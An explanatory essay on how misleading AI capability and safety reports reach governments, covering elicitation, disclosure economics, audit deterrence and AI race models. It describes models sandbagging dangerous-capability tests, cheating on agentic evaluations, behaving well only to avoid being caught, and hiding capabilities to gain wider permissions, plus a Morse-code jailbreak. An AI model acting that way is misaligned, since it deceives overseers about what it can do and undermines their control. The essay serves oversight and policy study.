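# Misleading reports of capability and safety to governments, and their effects on decisions

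## What counts as a misleading report to a government

Governments rely on reports for much of what they know about artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, test those models themselves and pass on some of the results. Government testing bodies and independent testers add their own findings, and intelligence services estimate what rival states can do. A *misleading report* leaves its reader with a false belief about what a system can do or how safe it is, whether through falsehood, omission or honest error. It counts as *misreporting* only if the reporter recklessly disregards its accuracy or knows that it misleads.

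In a hypothetical case, a developer tests whether its new model could help someone break into computer systems. Its test team gives the model 100 exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws, and the model solves 12. Company policy calls for extra precautions at 40, so the company tells a government agency that the model scored 12%, well below the level it considers dangerous. The agency doesn't object, and the company releases the model. A month later, independent researchers with better tools and more patience get the same model to solve 55 of the 100 exercises.

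The agency held a false belief on the day of the release, but the facts so far don't show whether anyone lied.

### What the tests measure

The 100 exercises are a *capability evaluation*, a test of what an AI system can do. A *safety evaluation* tests whether a system behaves acceptably and whether its safeguards hold. For example, it might test whether a model refuses to help a burglar, and whether it still refuses when the burglar claims to be a locksmith. A model's capability doesn't determine how well it is guarded, so neither kind of evaluation can substitute for the other. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes a system's capabilities from its propensity to use them, and describes the science of measuring either as at an early stage.

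*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out a system's best performance. They can reword the question, allow more attempts, supply software tools or train the model further on the task. In the invented case, elicitation accounts for the whole gap between 12 and 55. A capability score is therefore closer to a minimum than to a measurement, since 12 correct answers show that the model can solve 12 exercises under those conditions, but not that 12 is its limit. The Singapore document states more generally that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. A score can also overstate a model's skill, because models sometimes cheat. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*, which a US government testing body runs, refers to a write-up on how models do this in "agentic" evaluations (tests in which the model carries out a task over many steps).

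*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. The developer may arrange it, for instance by training the model to fail questions the company knows the agency will ask, or the model may do it without anyone at the company wanting it to. An accidentally poor result doesn't count. Sandbagging is hard to prove because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes, it is a shortfall from the model's true capability, which the tester may not know. Some also dispute how the word is used. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that in the paper it credits with coining the term, the experimenters had instructed the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. That result shows that a model can fail convincingly, which is useful to know if one distrusts the developer, but it is weak evidence that a model would do so without being told to. Later experiments replace the instruction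 with an incentive.

### The path from model to minister

The 12% figure passes from the model to the developer's test team, then to the company's leadership, the agency and finally the person who decides, and it can go wrong at each handover.

A report can mislead because of how the model behaved during testing. Suppose the model refuses 40 of the exercises because its training discourages hacking, and the scoring program counts each refusal as a failure. The agency then reads the low score as a lack of skill, when much of it reflects reluctance. The model might instead have deliberately underperformed (sandbagged), in which case the low score reflects neither a lack of skill nor reluctance.

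The test team may have allowed one attempt per exercise, a short time limit and no tools. It may also have worked hard on the wrong questions. The Singapore document mentions a system that gave out bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after its release. Testing plain English requests, however thoroughly, would not have found it. Even a correct score is hard to interpret. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, observes that it is hard to translate benchmark results into a level of risk, and so hard to set red lines. Someone at the invented company picked 40 as the danger mark, but nothing in the exercises shows how many real break-ins a score of 40 stands for.

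A company's leadership decides what information to share outside the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' written safety commitments, quotes one company that "aim[s] to share relevant information" with governments if it judges that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and where sharing would help. Even then, the information "may include" evaluation results. The paper gives this commitment 50% for sharing results with the relevant parties, which seems about right because the company states an intention to share but keeps every decision for itself. Under such wording, the developer with the 12% model would not have to tell the agency anything, because it judged that the model had not reached the threshold.

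The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a general information asymmetry. Developers know which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal evaluations, but they leave much of this undisclosed. Some of their reasons are legitimate. For training data, the reasons the report lists include intellectual property, competitive advantage and security.

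The agency comes next. In the United States this would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit. It tests advanced models for dangers such as cyberattack and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers, according to the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* from its parent institute, NIST. (The page uses the unit's new official name, in keeping with a presidential order that agencies drop the words "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the order.) In Britain it would be the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a part of the Cabinet Office that studies the risks of advanced AI for governments. It tests the most powerful models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more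 funding to guard against AI risks*.

An agency can misread a developer's report, lack the staff to question it, or soften its own findings. Critics fear that the last could happen at CAISI, the US agency that tests AI, if someone alters or mutes its findings in deference to the industry. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, November 2026) cites two former officials who said that a White House office had recently asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official attributed an earlier plan to move three of its senior people to poor coordination with the Commerce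 Department. The critics are describing a possibility, but it is hard to rule out because CAISI has stopped publishing its research, leaving outsiders nothing to compare with what officials say.

Finally, a minister or president reads a page or a line, and qualifications tend to be left out at this stage. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee what UK AISI had concluded in a letter to him. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he read out the institute's conclusion that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, including its qualification, "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". He added in his own words that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Someone who heard only that phrase would come away more certain than the institute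 was. Nobody has shown the letter to be misleading. Most officials who summarise a technical finding for a minister do it in private, where no one can check whether they kept the qualifications.

### Four errors

A report can overstate or understate either capability or safety. Below is one example of a motive and one of a harm for each of these four errors. Whether misreporting would actually benefit whoever makes the report depends on penalties, rivals and the chance of discovery.

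| Error | A likely motive | A likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Capability overstated | A company wants public money to "catch up" with a foreign rival whose progress it exaggerates | The government enters a race against a rival that is not ahead |
| Capability understated | A developer wants to release a model without restrictions | A dangerous skill reaches the public before anyone has prepared for it |
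| Safety overstated | A developer wants to avoid months of further work on safeguards | Officials rely on safeguards that an attacker can get round |
| Safety understated | A company wants rules that keep a competitor's model off the market | The government blocks a system that would have done more good than harm |

Reports that understate a model's capability or overstate its safety push officials towards permitting it, and reports that understate its safety push them towards restricting it. Overstated capability has no fixed effect, so the direction of a report's error is not enough to predict the government's response. A ministry that believes a domestic model can design weapons may forbid its release, while one that believes the same of a foreign model may spend heavily on building its own.

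One report can also contain two of these errors, or disguise one as the other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological dangers, lists as a known fault giving results only for models with their safeguards on. Such results understate how dangerous a model would be if someone found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards) after its release. The low score is accurate as long as the safeguards hold, but a reader who takes it as a measure of capability will underestimate what the model can do because of an untested assumption about safety.

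Models can also contribute to reports that overstate their safety. *Propensities Please* describes evaluations in which a model picks the acceptable action to avoid getting caught. This makes the model appear better behaved than it is, whereas sandbagging makes a model appear less capable than it is.

### How a government can be misled without a lie

Go back to the 12% and suppose four different histories behind it.

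- *Falsehood.* The test team measured 55 and the company wrote 12.
- *Selective disclosure.* The team ran the exercises twice, with safeguards on (12) and with safeguards off (55), and the company sent only the lower figure. Everything in the report is true.
- *Weak testing.* The team allowed one attempt per exercise and stopped there. Nobody at the company ever saw a 55.
- *Honest error.* The team used the best methods anyone had, and the technique that raises the score to 55 was invented after the release.

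The agency receives the same sentence in every case. The falsehood is clearly misreporting, and the honest error clearly isn't. Selective disclosure and weak testing may or may not be, depending on what people at the company knew. If they left out the 55 because they expected it to alarm the agency, that is misreporting. If the agency had asked only about the version that customers would use, the only problem may be that it framed its question badly. A team that skips extra attempts because it has never thought of them is careless, but a team that skips them three weeks before a launch because it knows how they tend to affect a score is reckless. The evidence needed to distinguish these cases is in test logs and internal messages, so outsiders can often show that a report was misleading long before they can show misreporting, if they ever can.

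The last reader of a report can also end up wrong even if everyone who passed it on wrote a defensible sentence. For example, the test team writes "12 of 100, single attempt, no external tools". Leadership gets "12%, well under our threshold", and the agency gets "no significant capability for cyberattack". The minister reads "low cyber risk" and tells parliament that the model is safe, although nobody ran a safety evaluation. Each writer shortened the previous version, as people who write for busy superiors must.

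Silence can also mislead a government. *The Closing Window* warns that if governments have no visibility into AI development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It proposes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with legal protection for employees who speak up. Some laws now require reports from some developers. Where no law does, a company that stays silent has not lied, but the government still has a false picture.

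### Whether the report changed the decision

That a report misled someone does not show that it mattered. Three questions apply to any case, old or new:

1. Did the report reach the people who decided?
2. Did they act on it?
3. Would they have acted otherwise on a true report?

The letter to Burnham was not misleading, but it shows how hard it is to tell whether a report caused a decision. It certainly reached him. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that, at the same committee hearing, he announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain presides over the G20. But he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and a cyberattack had just knocked out services at the ministry that pays benefits and pensions. He might have made much the same speech after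 a calmer letter. Officials nearly always have several sources, so a decision that follows a report was not necessarily caused by it.

The comparison with a true report can also depend on what the government was able to do. If the agency in the invented case is American, "lets the release go ahead" overstates its role. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and so is the framework for testing frontier models that the White House finalised in August 2026 and had still not published in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. The release might still have gone ahead on the same day if the agency had known that the model could solve 55 exercises. The false figure would still have mattered, because with the true one officials could have warned hospitals and banks to repair their software first.

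Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Economic and political theory can show when a false report would benefit the sender and how a rival would respond, but not whether anyone has sent one. Past estimates of foreign weapons are more directly relevant, because historians can compare what leaders read with what the other side had, and then look at what the leaders did. Regulated industries such as car-making supply cases in which investigators recovered what a company knew about its own test results, which is missing from most disputes about AI. Experiments on AI evaluations can measure the errors introduced by the model and the test team, but they do not follow those errors to the ministers who make decisions. The record of AI reports to governments up to late 2026 is the most direct evidence but also the shortest, and much of it relies on the companies' own statements. The problem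 of *verification* is how far a government can check a report without relying on the reporter's honesty.

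## When a developer gains by misreporting

The invented company had a reason to prefer a score of 12 to one of 55, because a score of 40 would have triggered its own extra precautions. It would have preferred the 55 when reporting to an investor. A developer can therefore gain by either understating or overstating its results, and how well this works depends on what the reader suspects and can check.

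### What a developer wants others to believe

A developer can attract money by overstating its model's capability. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes investors and government agencies that allocate funds partly on benchmark scores, which sends more capital to whoever scores highest. A ministry choosing a supplier similarly favours high scorers. Overstatement might also benefit a developer through regulation. If a company already has elaborate safeguards, alarming claims about its own model could persuade a government to demand the same safeguards from smaller rivals that can't afford them. That motive is hard to establish, because a company that was sincerely afraid of its model would make the same claims.

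For dangerous skills, developers have an incentive to understate capability instead. Frontier developers have tied their own release decisions to capability thresholds, and EU law obliges providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, so a high score can mean delay, expense or a restricted launch. Regulators can't observe capability directly, so they rely on published scores, technical reports, audits and news of accidents. The outside evaluators who might help them may be selling services to the companies they assess. Dave and colleagues simulate all these actors to generate hypotheses, not to forecast. They allow a developer's published score to rise but never fall, because they assume companies report this way.

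A company can act on both motives at once, because investors care mostly about general skills such as writing software, while a safety agency asks about hacking or pathogens. The company can report high on the first and low on the second. This is technically possible. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) cites experiments in which models did badly on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their ordinary benchmark scores. But some of these skills are closely related, and an agency ought to be suspicious if a model writes excellent software but can't find a flaw in anyone else's.

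### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose first that the agency has only the developer's word. Economists call communication *cheap talk* when a false statement carries no direct penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what a well-informed sender will tell a receiver whose decision affects both. The sender divides the range of possibilities into bands and reveals only which band the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more informative the communication can be.

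A small example shows why the agency can't rely on exact numbers. Suppose a model's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The agency wants to set the strictness of its restrictions equal to the capability, and the developer always wants them 10 points looser. If the agency believed exact figures, a developer whose model was at 52 would report 42. The agency would work this out and stop believing exact figures. It can still believe a report limited to two words, with "low" meaning under 70 and "high" meaning above. The agency responds to "low" by setting strictness at 35, the middle of that band, and to "high" by setting it at 85. A developer at exactly 70 would like 60, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Every developer below 70 prefers to say "low" and every developer above 70 prefers "high", so they all report honestly.

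With a gap of 10 points, a scale with more than two grades is not stable. Developers prefer to report "low", which is also the vaguer grade because it covers 70% of the range. With a gap of 5 points, three grades are possible, and with a gap of 25 or more, the agency learns nothing from the report.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when both sides want the same thing, and talk is worthless when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Developers and governments are somewhere in between. Neither wants a model to help a terrorist, but they can disagree about how many months of delay are justified to make that less likely.

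The agency in this model is left ignorant but not misled, because it knows how far the developer's interests differ from its own and discounts the developer's reports accordingly. Real officials may not know whether the gap is 5 points or 25, and one who assumes it is zero will take a report of "low" at face value. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) study agencies that allocate resources by score, such as those that house the homeless. They conclude that without audits, the only scoring rule that gives nobody a reason to lie is one that ignores self-reported information.

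### Claims that a developer can prove

Now suppose a developer can withhold a result but can't forge one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this case and cheap talk at opposite ends of a continuum. Most AI reports probably fall between them, since an agency could rerun some of the tests if it had the model and the staff.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that concealment tends to fail when claims can be proved. Suppose four developers have safeguards that stop 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of attacks. The agency knows the four scores but not which developer has which, and it assumes that any silent developer has the average score of the silent ones. If all four stayed silent, the agency would assume 60% for each, so the two best developers prove their scores. The average of the remaining two is 40%, so the developer at 50% proves its score as well.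 The agency can then infer that the one developer still silent is at 30%. Economists call this *unraveling*. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the everyday example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime. A buyer who understands unraveling would ask to see the other charts.

This result would let a government learn everything just by being suspicious, but according to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), it holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the receiver knows that the sender is informed.

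Ronald Dye (1985) dropped the second condition. Suppose half of all developers never ran the attack test, and an untested developer can't prove that it is untested. The untested developers average 60, and a tested developer with a bad result can pass as one of them by staying silent. In the four-developer example, the agency's fair estimate for a silent developer is then about 53. The developers with results of 50 and 30 do better by staying silent, and only those with 70 and 90 disclose their results.

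Robert Verrecchia (1983) dropped the first assumption, that disclosure costs nothing. If proving a score costs a developer the equivalent of 25 points, a developer with a 50 ends up with 25 by disclosing, which is worse than being mistaken for the developer with a 30. It therefore stays silent, and the agency can no longer infer that a silent developer has the worst score. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) says these costs can include verification, data collection, and litigation by employees, regulators or competitors. For an AI developer, they could also include the risk that a detailed account of a weakness teaches someone to exploit it. A company usually knows these costs better than outsiders do, so an agency can't easily tell a developer with a legitimate secret from one with something to hide.

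Bertomeu and colleagues also show that, contrary to a common claim, full disclosure can survive a moderate cost of disclosing. This happens when very bad outcomes are common enough that being grouped with the worst cases is worse than bearing the cost. More developers would therefore report to an agency that seriously believed a silent developer might be hiding a catastrophe. When Bertomeu and colleagues fit their model to company managers' earnings forecasts, they find that managers volunteer a good deal of bad news, more than older models with a single fixed cost allow. Real companies can disclose either more or less than the four-developer example predicts.

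Punishing silence doesn't always increase disclosure. In a 2017 model by Dye, discussed in *Damages and Materiality* (2024), a seller who hid bad news must compensate buyers for what they overpaid. Raising the damages reduces disclosure, because buyers who expect compensation no longer offer less to sellers who stay silent. A fine paid to the treasury wouldn't insure buyers in this way, so the problem applies more to compensation schemes than to fines.

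### Choosing not to know

In Dye's 1985 model, developers without a test result are simply uninformed, but a real developer decides whether to run the test, and usually decides in private.

Escudé (2023), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, studies a sender who can investigate in secret and can misreport her findings only within limits. As long as she can prove at least some good news, she reveals everything she has learned and influences the outcome by controlling what she learns.

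Suppose an agency thinks a model is 60% likely to be safe and will permit release if that probability reaches 80%. The model would have a 60% chance of passing a test that perfectly separates safe models from unsafe ones. The developer instead designs an easier test, which every safe model passes and 37.5% of unsafe ones also pass. The model now has a 75% chance of passing, and a pass raises the probability that it is safe to 80%, enough for release. The developer reports every result truthfully and the agency reasons correctly, yet 37.5% of unsafe models are approved.

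Escudé's remedy is to give a developer credit only for conclusive good news, so that it has to run the decisive test to get any benefit. This works in a theoretical model where such a test exists. But current evaluations can't rule out a harmful capability, as the Singapore document notes, so an agency that insisted on conclusive proof of safety would approve nothing.

A developer can also test thoroughly and then submit only some of the results. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a close parallel in finance. Investors don't know how long a fund has been trading in private, so its manager can present a selected stretch as the whole record. Unraveling fails because the manager can't prove, and the investors can't tell, that no further evidence exists. A developer that runs 30 evaluations and submits 12 is in the same position. If the law requires a named test, the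 developer can't claim it didn't run that test, but it still decides how much effort to put into elicitation.

### How much detection makes honesty pay

If a government can check some reports and punish false ones, the question becomes how often it must catch them. Let V be what a developer gains from a false report compared with a true one, L the loss it suffers if caught, and p the probability of getting caught. If the developer is caught it also forfeits V. On average a false report then brings (1 − p)V − pL, and a true one brings nothing extra. Lying doesn't pay when pL is at least (1 − p)V, which rearranges to

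p ≥ V / (V + L).

Bańka and Chudziak use essentially this condition in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a study of AI trading agents that must justify their proposals to an AI risk manager. The example below applies the condition with V set at $50 million. Its figures are illustrative.

| Loss if caught (L) | Detection needed (p) |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 98% |
| $50 million | 50% |
| $450 million | 10% |
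| $1 billion | 5% |

The probability p is the chance that anyone checks multiplied by the chance that a check exposes the lie. If an agency examines one report in five and its tests expose half of the false ones it examines, p is 10%. To deter a false report, the developer's loss if caught must then be $450 million.

Two complications make deterrence harder than the table suggests. First, a company caught lying may keep what it gained. A model released in March will already have won customers if someone discovers in December that test results are missing. If the developer keeps V, the condition for deterrence becomes p ≥ V / L, and for any L below $50 million lying is profitable even when detection is certain. Second, honest testing may cost more than perfunctory testing. (Bańka and Chudziak allow for different reporting costs, although their printed inequality swaps the two, which makes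 no difference when they are equal.) If proper elicitation would have cost an extra $5 million, a developer facing an L of $1 million is better off skipping it and getting caught.

Fines are only part of L. A developer might also lose government contracts, have to withdraw the model, face lawsuits from customers or shareholders, and find officials doubting every later report. Escudé says reputation, disclosure rules and contracts keep a sender's claims near the truth, and calls reputation the key but imperfect reason for trusting credit-rating agencies. Much of this loss depends on publicity, so an agency that settles a case quietly gives up much of its deterrent. The person who signs the report may not bear the company's L. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch and who plans to leave next year may have very little to lose.

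The least certain number is p, the chance that a false report is caught, because an agency can count the false reports it caught but not those it missed. Deterrence depends on what the developer believes p to be, and staff who wrote the evaluation may think, with some reason, that no outsider will ever find its weak spot.

The agency can at least choose which reports to check. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) imagine students who grade their own home exams and a teacher who can call some of them in to resit. Her best policy is to check high claims more often, because students have the most to gain from making them. If the harshest penalty for cheating is a zero and she wants every grade to be exact, she must check everyone who claims more than zero. She can check fewer students if the penalties are harsher or if she tolerates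 some error. For example, if she gives everybody at least 50, she can ignore all claims up to 50 and call in a student who claims 80 only 38% of the time. With dangerous capabilities, developers gain by reporting low scores, so the agency should check those more often.

When there is a single threshold, such as the invented company's 40, a dishonest developer gains the same from any false score below it. Estornell and colleagues show that the agency should then choose whom to check at random, with equal probability, from all those who could have gained by lying. If it checked only scores from 35 to 39, a dishonest developer would report 12 to avoid being checked.

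The checks can also be wrong. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that standard statistical tests of compliance don't account for the provider's incentives. Suppose a test passes only 5% of bad models, a pass is worth $50 million, and an application costs $1 million. A provider that submits a model that ought to fail would still win $2.5 million on average, more than the cost of applying. All this also assumes that the auditor has no stake in the result, and experience in other industries gives little reason to take that for granted.

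### Why low scores are easier to fake

Bergemann and colleagues build a theory in which an agent can conceal capabilities but can't fake them. For example, a model that can solve 55 exercises can stop at 12, but one that can solve only 12 can't score 55 unless it cheats. The agent in their theory is the AI system itself, which behaves as if it cared about the permissions it will receive after the test. It needn't be scheming deliberately. If developers retrain every model they catch misbehaving, the behaviour that remains may be whatever they fail to notice.

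In the paper's main example, a human tests the system and then sets a ceiling on what it may do, such as a spending limit. Systems differ in capability and in bias, meaning how much further they would go than the human wants, and a more biased system calls for a lower ceiling. In this example, systems will reveal their true capability only if the ceiling never falls as demonstrated capability rises. If it falls anywhere, a stronger system can imitate a weaker one and get more freedom.

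What testing achieves then depends on how bias varies with capability. If more capable systems are less biased, the ideal ceiling rises with capability. Weak, badly biased systems would like the generous treatment but can't pass the test for it, so the human does as well as if she had known everything from the start. The bad case is when bias grows with capability. In one illustration, with capability running up to 1, the ideal ceiling climbs to about 0.79 and then drops to 0.70 for the most capable system, which would therefore do better by performing at 0.79. The human can do no better than to set one ceiling for all systems, somewhere between those two figures, and she would have done equally well without the test.

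The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all of which Bergemann and colleagues quote, set stricter requirements before release for models with greater measured capability, so a model that scores low faces fewer requirements. Such rules are sensible if scores are honest, but they also give developers a reason to understate capability. An agency could weaken that incentive by applying the same precautions to every model above a certain size, whatever its score, or by granting wider permissions only to developers that demonstrate both high capability and safeguards to match.

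Their paper doesn't model the companies, but the asymmetry seems to apply to them too. If a developer tells a ministry that its model has a skill, the ministry can ask for a demonstration, but no demonstration can establish that a model *lacks* a skill. Understated capability should therefore be harder to expose than overstated capability, at least for a government with access to the model. For safety, overstatement is harder to expose, because a badly behaved model can behave well during a test.

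The paper is a preliminary draft, partly funded by a UK AISI grant. Its example is deliberately simple, with one round of testing and bias tied to capability by a known formula. Concealment may also be harder than the paper assumes, since it mentions a technique that adds a little random noise to a model to bring out abilities it was hiding. The assumption that fits governments worst is that the human sticks to the rule she announced. Under a common ceiling, officials who have seen a system perform at the top of the scale must allow it more freedom than they would now choose. If developers expect officials to tighten the limit anyway, they again have a reason to hide a high score.

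## How beliefs about a rival change a technology race

A false report, if believed, may lead an agency to set the wrong rules for a developer, and may also lead a rival company or state to build its own system more or less carefully than it otherwise would. Researchers have modelled rival companies and rival states in much the same way.

### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a *capability*, which is how fast it could go with no precautions, and chooses a level of *safety* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.4, there is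 a 60% chance of a disaster that ruins everybody.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on *enmity*. With enmity at 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0.5, a rival's success is worth half as much as the team's own.

The model has three information conditions, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. A team of AI researchers can know what money and talent it has and still not know its own capability, because it doesn't know how hard the problem is.

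With two fully informed teams, the leader wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a higher safety, the follower would do better by overtaking. At 0.6, for example, the follower could win with a safety just under 0.4 and get about 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it lost.

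Suppose the true lead is still 0.2, but both sides believe a report that puts it at 0.05. The leader cuts its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 90%. The leader still wins, by more than it expected. Its false belief alone causes the added risk, because even a follower that knew the truth couldn't overtake a leader whose safety was already down to 0.1. This example illustrates what misreporting could do, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whatever the teams know about capabilities is true.

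Neither team would want to spread that report, because it cuts the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.05. In this example, the teams gain when the gap looks wider than it is. Suppose the true lead is 0.05, but the follower hides its progress and the leader believes it is 0.2 ahead. The leader then races less hard, at a safety level of 0.4, and the follower wins with a safety level just under 0.35. The follower's payoff rises from 0.05 to about 0.35. The deceived leader's payoff also rises, from 0.1 to about 0.17, because a disaster is less likely. A false report that the race is close is therefore more likely to come from an honest mistake or from someone with other interests, such as a company seeking public money to "catch up".

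### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues find that a technology race is safest when nobody knows any team's capability. Each team then has the same chance of winning and can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would change who wins.

When each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more care, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader cuts safety if a rival is close behind. If capabilities vary widely, a close second is more common than a field of weak teams, so making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them secret.

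The figures below apply the paper's formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.5.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 23% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 16% |

When teams are bitter enemies, most of the extra danger comes from each team learning its own capability, and learning the rival's as well adds little. When the rivalry is milder, publishing every team's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in some cases and keep it secret in others, although they note that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

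A government deciding whether to publish evaluation results can't choose the first row, because developers already know a good deal about their own models. It can choose only between the second and third rows, and for that choice the race model gives no general reason to avoid disclosure.

### When disclosure helps

In the model above, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the outcome. Two states make the same trade between safety and speed, and a parameter called *decisiveness* sets how reliably the better performer wins. If decisiveness is 0, each state has an equal chance of winning. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time when decisiveness is 6, and about 88% of the time when it is 20. In the limit of infinite decisiveness, the better performer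 always wins and the leader's safety again equals its lead divided by enmity.

Revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, because the follower has little hope of catching up and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. But if they discover they are close, they cut safety sharply.

The second effect is strong only in a decisive race. If luck matters a great deal, a state that skips a precaution barely improves its odds of winning, so the risk of disaster isn't worth taking even against an equal. As decisiveness falls, evenly matched states that know each other's capability quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, since many of them already expect to be well ahead or well behind. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, disclosure lowers the risk of disaster compared with private knowledge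 when decisiveness is below about 6, and raises it when decisiveness is higher. When decisiveness is close to 0, no state skips precautions under any condition.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging how decisive a race is by how confident the participants are about the path ahead, since decisiveness can't be measured directly. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take, and it pressed ahead despite fears about safety. By the same reasoning, a race to build a larger version of a familiar AI model is more decisive than a search for a new method. A report that exaggerates how predictable progress is can therefore make a race more dangerous, even if it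 contains no false claims about the rival.

Their other historical cases are suggestive. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. American overestimates of Soviet missiles in the 1950s fit the case of a state that takes risks because it thinks it is behind. But they chose these cases as illustrations, and each has other explanations. For example, Washington would probably have reacted to Sputnik however decisive the space race was.

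In a shorter summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also point out that leading AI companies published capability results while investing significantly in safety, which they say the original model fails to predict. This is weak evidence against the model, which predicts less safety in a close race. Companies could spend substantially on safety and still spend less than they would have without rivals, and nobody knows how much that would have been.

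### Progress that stays hidden

The models so far give each side one decision, so nobody can respond to what a rival does. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Whether such a pause could last depends on how soon each company would notice the others breaking it.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. If either firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster. They can avoid it by *pacing*, or advancing only as fast as safety research does. Each firm has a reason to pace if it expects the other to start racing in response to any burst of speed.

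If a new model stays hidden inside the company for some time before its release, however, a firm that speeds up in secret can use the whole delay to build a lead. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of development at full speed. The firms can't sustain pacing when the risk of disaster is low, however short the delay, but they can when the risk is high, however long the delay. At intermediate risk, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough, and even then both firms will race if each expects the other to.

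Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as the independent testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. This would work only if the evaluators saw the strongest internal model. If a company showed them a weaker one, the delay would continue but appear to have ended.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that cannot resume racing once they stop. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, neither gains by stopping first, and both may race until disaster is certain. Faster detection usually helps, but it can backfire when each firm has moderate doubts about whether the other is rational enough ever to stop. A firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, which can eliminate an outcome in which both would have stopped at once, though even faster detection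 restores it.

These results favour openness more than the earlier ones do because they concern a continuing race. A team that learns its rival's position in a race with a single decision can only work out how much safety to give up, but in a continuing race it can also make its own restraint depend on the rival's.

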